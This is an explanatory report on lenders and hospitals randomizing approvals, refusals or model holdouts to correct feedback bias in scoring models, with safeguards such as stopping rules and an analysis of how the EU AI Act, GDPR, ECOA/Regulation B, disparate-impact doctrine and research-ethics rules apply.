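An institution can reduce most of these harms by randomizing extra approvals instead of refusals wherever it can, and by limiting what each person can lose. For instance, a lender could make its random loans small, although the results might not apply to larger loans.

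The institution should also exclude people for whom a bad result would be too serious, such as patients who need a sepsis alert or loan applicants already in severe debt. It then learns nothing about them from the draw, and should say so when it reports its results. A hospital that scores the same patients every year could also exempt those it held out last time.

A stopping rule protects people if the results are worse than expected. The lender in the earlier example planned 200 random loans and expected about a quarter to default. It could make 50 first, wait for the outcomes, and stop if 25 or more defaulted. If the true default rate were 25%, this rule would almost never stop the test by mistake. If two thirds of borrowers defaulted, it would stop the test about 99% of the time and spare the other 150 people. The lender has to release the loans in stages because defaults take months to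 appear.

Disclosure is harder when knowing about the test could change people's behaviour. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the experiment to participants afterwards if telling them in advance would distort it. An institution can also publish a general notice that it randomizes some decisions, giving the odds and the reasons, without telling each person which group they are in. This isn't enough for a randomly approved loan, because the borrower needs to know, before accepting the loan, that the lender has doubts about repayment.

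The lender could compensate borrowers who default by writing off the debt and, where the rules allow, keeping the default off their credit records. If it promised this in advance, some people who could repay might not, and the test would overstate the default rate. It could instead decide on compensation before the test and announce it only after recording the outcomes. This would mean hiding the plan from borrowers, though the plan benefits them.

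Finally, the institution should decide in advance how it will use the results and when the randomization will end. Once a lender has good evidence that a group repays, it should start lending to that group normally. If the evidence clearly shows that the group does not repay, the lender should stop the random loans or make only the few needed to notice a change. A hospital should likewise end each holdout when it has enough data for the next update, and stop using holdouts if successive updates barely change the score. In the pre-eclampsia plan, holding out another 3,100 women after that point would cause about ten more cases and teach the hospital very little.

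## Legal limits on random decisions

The EU's AI Act and American credit law don't mention random approvals, holdouts or lotteries, so an institution that wants to randomize has to apply rules written for ordinary decisions. Courts have tested very little of how those rules apply to randomization, and many of the conclusions below are therefore inferences from the legal texts.

### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

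The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on high-risk systems. Deman (2026) lists the uses that count as high-risk, which include hiring, public benefits and essential private services such as credit scoring of individuals. A lender's credit model would therefore be high-risk, but a fraud model like Stripe's probably would not, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

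Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". A lender that retrains its model on its own loans has this kind of loop. The article does not prescribe a method, though random approvals would be an obvious remedy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, also links the provision to selection bias.

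Under that analysis, Article 15(4) covers only systems that learn online, meaning they update continuously. It is unclear whether this includes a model that a lender refits once a year, but two other provisions probably do cover it. Article 15(1) requires a system to be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and a feedback loop can reduce its accuracy. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

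Article 15(1) also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently", a word the Act doesn't define. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* offers one reading, that accuracy should vary little over time. A lottery with fixed odds would satisfy that reading, even though two identical applicants could get different answers.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system, rather than on the deployer that uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. If a lender buys its model, the vendor must address feedback loops, but only the lender can make random loans, so the two would have to agree by contract on any random lending.

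None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is not settled whether yearly retraining counts as such a change. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

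The Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go into service, and these rules generally require participants' informed consent. A lender that tests a new model on randomly chosen applicants before launch may therefore need their consent, but random approvals in a system already in service seem to fall outside these rules.

The 2026 changes also let deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. A lender could use such data to check whether randomly approved borrowers from a minority repay more often than its model predicted.

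### Explaining a draw under data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A lender, for example, may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When the lender relies on contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human review and contest the result.

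A vendor can't avoid these rules just by leaving the final decision to its client. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores but doesn't grant or refuse loans. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The court's next major ruling on credit scores, in February 2025, concerned how companies must explain automated assessments. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains, Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that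 she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

The ruling didn't involve a random draw, but if a lender uses one, an explanation that omits it doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. The lender would probably have to disclose the draw, and perhaps the odds.

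### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires American lenders to give refused applicants the reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant's score was too low. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, which gives short residence in an area and a recent change of job as examples of useful reasons.

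The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered and include every principal one. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample letters with a checklist of reasons and a line for "other", but ticking the closest reason isn't enough if it wasn't the real one.

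In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one on credit refusals based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the CFPB did not question the documents' conclusions in its withdrawal notice. Regulation B still requires creditors to give specific reasons for a refusal.

### Disparate impact

A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, such as a race or sex. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, so the Black approval rate is 66.7% of the white rate. If the lender also approves a random 2% of the applicants the model rejects, the rates become 60.8% and 41.2%, and the ratio rises to 67.8%. If it instead rejects a random 2% of the applicants the model approves, the rates fall to 58.8% and 39.2%, and the ratio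 stays at 66.7%.

A uniform draw therefore shouldn't create a disparate impact of its own, but it doesn't protect the underlying score from a challenge. Unequal odds need more care, because even a neutral criterion, such as favouring people with thin credit files in order to learn about them, could affect groups differently. A lender that gives women or Black applicants better odds because of their sex or race is treating people differently on a prohibited basis. ECOA makes an exception for special programmes that help disadvantaged groups, but a new CFPB rule restricts it for profit-making lenders. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), those lenders may still base a programme on religion, marital status, age or public assistance income, under stricter conditions.

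The same rule, which the CFPB published in April 2026, removes disparate impact from Regulation B. The CFPB argues that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and that these words don't refer to a practice's effects. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the rule carries out executive-order directives. In April 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order couldn't repeal a statute, but agencies could change their own regulations.

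The CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Two fair-lending organizations and two consultancies had sued in May to overturn it, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. The federal employment statute still explicitly recognizes disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has recognized it in housing law, which also covers mortgages. An employer or mortgage lender that runs a lottery therefore can't assume that the doctrine no longer applies.

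### The same lender with two kinds of draw

The lender in the earlier example approves a random 200 of the 10,000 people it refused. Suppose another lender refuses a random 200 of the 10,000 people it approved, and both make fully automated decisions. The table shows how the rules would probably apply if each lender operated in both the EU and the United States.

| Rule | Approving 200 refused applicants | Refusing 200 approved applicants | How settled |
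|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, feedback loops (from December 2027) | Helps the lender comply | Doesn't help, because it reveals nothing about repayment | Inference |
| GDPR, explanation | The lender explains the score, and probably the draw, to the 9,800 still refused | The lender explains to the 200 that the draw caused the refusal | The duty is settled, but its application to a draw is inference |
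| Regulation B, specific reasons | The 9,800 get reasons based on the score | The 200 get the draw as the reason | The duty is settled, but nobody has tested a draw as a reason |
| Disparate impact | A uniform draw slightly narrows relative gaps | A uniform draw leaves relative gaps unchanged | The arithmetic is certain, but the status of the doctrine under ECOA is disputed |
| Duty to check that borrowers can repay | Limits who can enter the draw | Not triggered | The duty is settled for many loans, but its application to a draw is inference |

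The last row lists the main legal obstacle to random approvals. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender may grant a loan only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. American law requires lenders to consider ability to repay for mortgages and credit cards. Monedo's random loans, two thirds of which went bad, would be hard to justify under the directive. A lender that breaks even at 83% repayment could justify random approvals more easily, because it also refuses people with, say, a 75% chance of repaying. It could restrict the draw to such applicants, though the directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage.

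For random refusals, "not drawn" is probably the right reason but too short. The 200 applicants passed the scoring stage, and the CFPB's commentary requires the reason to come from the part of the process they failed. A lender that wrote "limited credit experience" would give a false reason. But "not drawn" alone closely resembles the "internal policy" reason that Regulation B rejects. A fuller statement would be safer, for example that the applicant met the lender's credit standards but the lender refused a random 2% of such applications. A regulator could still object that Congress wanted reasons people could learn from.

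The commentary covers loan applications that a score neither approves nor refuses but passes to a person for judgement. If that person refuses the loan, the reasons given must come from both the score and the person's judgement. By analogy, a lender that holds a lottery among applicants near the cut-off should tell those who lose about both the score and the draw.

The GDPR also makes random refusals difficult. A lender could hardly argue that refusing someone at random is necessary for a contract, so it would probably need the applicant's explicit consent. If a refused applicant then asked for human review, the reviewer would see an application that met every standard. If reviewers approved these applications, the random draw would affect only applicants who didn't ask for review.

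### When a clinical holdout counts as research

A lender's internal test doesn't normally need approval from an ethics board, but a hospital's might. In the United States, the Common Rule governs human research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many hospitals apply it more widely. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Quality improvement, such as changing a hospital's procedures to improve its own care, falls outside that definition.

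Randomizing a holdout doesn't determine whether it is quality improvement or research. If a hospital withholds a score from some patients only to refit the score for its own use, it can reasonably argue that this is quality improvement. If it also wants to find out whether such scores help patients in general, or to supply a score to other hospitals, the holdout looks more like research. The federal office that oversees the Common Rule advises that an intention to publish isn't enough by itself to make a project research.

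Institutions can find it hard to tell in advance whether a project needs ethics review. In 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections concluded that Johns Hopkins University had wrongly exempted a project that introduced a safety checklist in Michigan intensive care units and measured infection rates. The office later added that the project would probably have qualified for a quick review and been allowed to proceed without patients' consent.

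British guidance is stricter about randomization. The health service's online decision tool generally classes a study as research if it randomizes participants, departs from accepted care or aims at generalizable findings. Under these criteria, a random holdout for the ASPRE score would need ethical review even if the hospital used the results only to update the score.

An American ethics board can waive patients' consent if, among other conditions, the study poses minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. A holdout for a score like SPARRA might qualify. A risk of one extra case of pre-eclampsia per 310 women is harder to call minimal, and a study that withheld a proven sepsis alert would almost certainly not qualify.

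### Requirements to randomize and limits on vendors

Some laws require random selection in particular public programmes. American immigration law, for example, requires the government to issue diversity visas in random order. Federal agencies must also estimate their improper payments, normally from statistically valid samples, and the IRS's random audits have a similar purpose. Neither the AI Act nor Regulation B requires a lender or employer to randomize, and neither bans it outright. The AI Act's Article 15(4) could encourage random approvals once it applies, if regulators or standards bodies accept them as a way to address feedback loops.

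Neither the AI Act nor American credit law limits the share of a market that may rely on one vendor's model. Competition law can restrain a dominant vendor that abuses its position, but a vendor can lawfully become dominant by selling a better product. The closest rule in European finance is probably the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires banks to assess their dependence on individual technology suppliers. It mainly addresses failures and cyberattacks at suppliers, so a bank could comply fully while refusing the same applicants as every other client of its vendor.
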